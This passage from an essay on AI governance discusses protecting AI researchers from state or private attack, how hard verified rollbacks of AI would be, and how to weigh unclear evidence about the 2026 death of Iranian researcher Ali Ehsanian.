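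Know-how could make those methods insufficient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question how secrets about algorithms would affect the time a state needs to rebuild its AI after agreeing to roll it back. It warns that this time may be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. States might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it appears difficult to check that they had. Inspectors would want to ask the people who trained a deleted system whether copies existed and how quickly someone could make it again. After an attack on researchers, a government could refuse such interviews for the same innocent reason as Iran, so inspectors would learn little from the refusal.

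Governments could try to protect their researchers before anyone attacks them. Frazier argues that the United States guards computing power, data, algorithms and energy in various ways but has no clear strategy for protecting its AI experts. He offers three ways to do it:

- The government could run a voluntary program modeled on witness protection, which costs a little over $80,000 a year for each person. It could move a researcher from an isolated area to a city with more police.
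- It could subsidize companies that improve the security of their own staff.
- Companies could share travel plans, threatening messages and other warning signs with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security.

He sees drawbacks in his plan. Gathering experts in a few cities might make them easier to find, and some researchers may not trust the government with the information. He cites Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist whose own government kept a file on him from 1929 and arrested him in 1940.

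Some of these measures would also make a later bargain harder than others would. A guard at a researcher's door makes an attack less useful without hiding anything about the work. Moving a team to a secret site would protect it too, but a rival could no longer observe the project and might suspect that it was racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They write about data centers, but the same concern could apply to concealed staff. Frazier's second and third options would raise this concern least.

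### Deaths that nobody has explained

A government may have to judge an attacker's aims before it knows whether there was an attack. Two Iranian cases involve people whom Iranian media called AI experts. One died during Israel's strikes on Tehran in June 2025, perhaps only because a building opposite his home exploded. If so, his death is not evidence of what Israel wanted to do to Iranian AI. The strike on Sharif University's data center in April 2026 is better evidence of that, though it had several possible purposes.

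The other man, Ali Ehsanian, died in Nice on 28 March 2026, while Iran was at war with Israel and the United States. According to i24NEWS's *Chercheur iranien assassiné à Nice*, someone killed him in front of his home, and French authorities have charged a 15-year-old with murder and are holding the boy while they look for a motive. i24NEWS also reported that nobody had published evidence of a foreign operation. Israel Hayom (2026), which gives no motive either, reported that French police considered the case unsolved and had not ruled out murder. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a prosecutor would not charge someone with a murder that the police were not sure had happened.

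Ynet's *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (2026) reports that in May the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry called Ehsanian's death "very bitter," connected it with the killings of two other Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism and terrorism. The remarks Ynet relays did not attribute the death to Israel. In June Press TV blamed the Mossad, on the grounds that Ehsanian had cooperated with the defense ministry during his military service and had skills that could in principle help to operate drones. It conceded that his work for the ministry had not involved weapons design.

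He was early in his career, though Press TV called him an AI pioneer. According to his page at EURECOM, the French institute where he did his doctorate, his thesis was about machine learning for 6G wireless networks. His master's thesis was about the security of wireless communication. That background might interest an intelligence service, but it would also interest a telecommunications company.

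Press TV concluded from this one death that the shift from killing nuclear scientists to killing AI researchers revealed an enemy whose objective was "Iranian science and technological progress as a whole." Suppose an Iranian official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Israel has such a broad aim, and would raise this to 60 percent if he knew that Israel had killed an AI researcher for his work. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Israel killed Ehsanian, his estimate should rise only to about 33 percent (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3). If he is 90 percent sure, it should rise to 57 percent. The size of the increase depends mostly on how confident he is that Israel killed Ehsanian, and there is almost no public evidence about who did.

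The official can also go wrong by counting the same belief twice. If he blames Israel because he already thinks it wants to destroy Iranian science, and then treats the death as proof that it does, he becomes more certain without learning anything new. A state that kills in secret will get the blame for deaths it did not cause, and it can do little to reassure anyone about those, because its denials sound the same whether or not it was responsible.

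Some people have made the same mistake in the United States, where unsupported theories have linked the deaths and disappearances of American scientists as though they were a campaign. In any large group, some people will die violently or vanish in a given year. If 100,000 people work in a field and 5 in every 100,000 are murdered each year, five will be murdered in an average year without any foreign state being involved. Someone who collects such cases and ignores ordinary deaths can make them look like a pattern.

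Private violence makes the pattern still harder to interpret. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* describes alleged attacks in the United States by people hostile to AI. In one, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." In another, four days later and about 2,000 miles away, investigators found online writings in which the suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. No court has yet established these allegations. If a prominent AI researcher died in an attack, American investigators would have to consider people like these as well as foreign governments, and a promise from Beijing could not stop such people.
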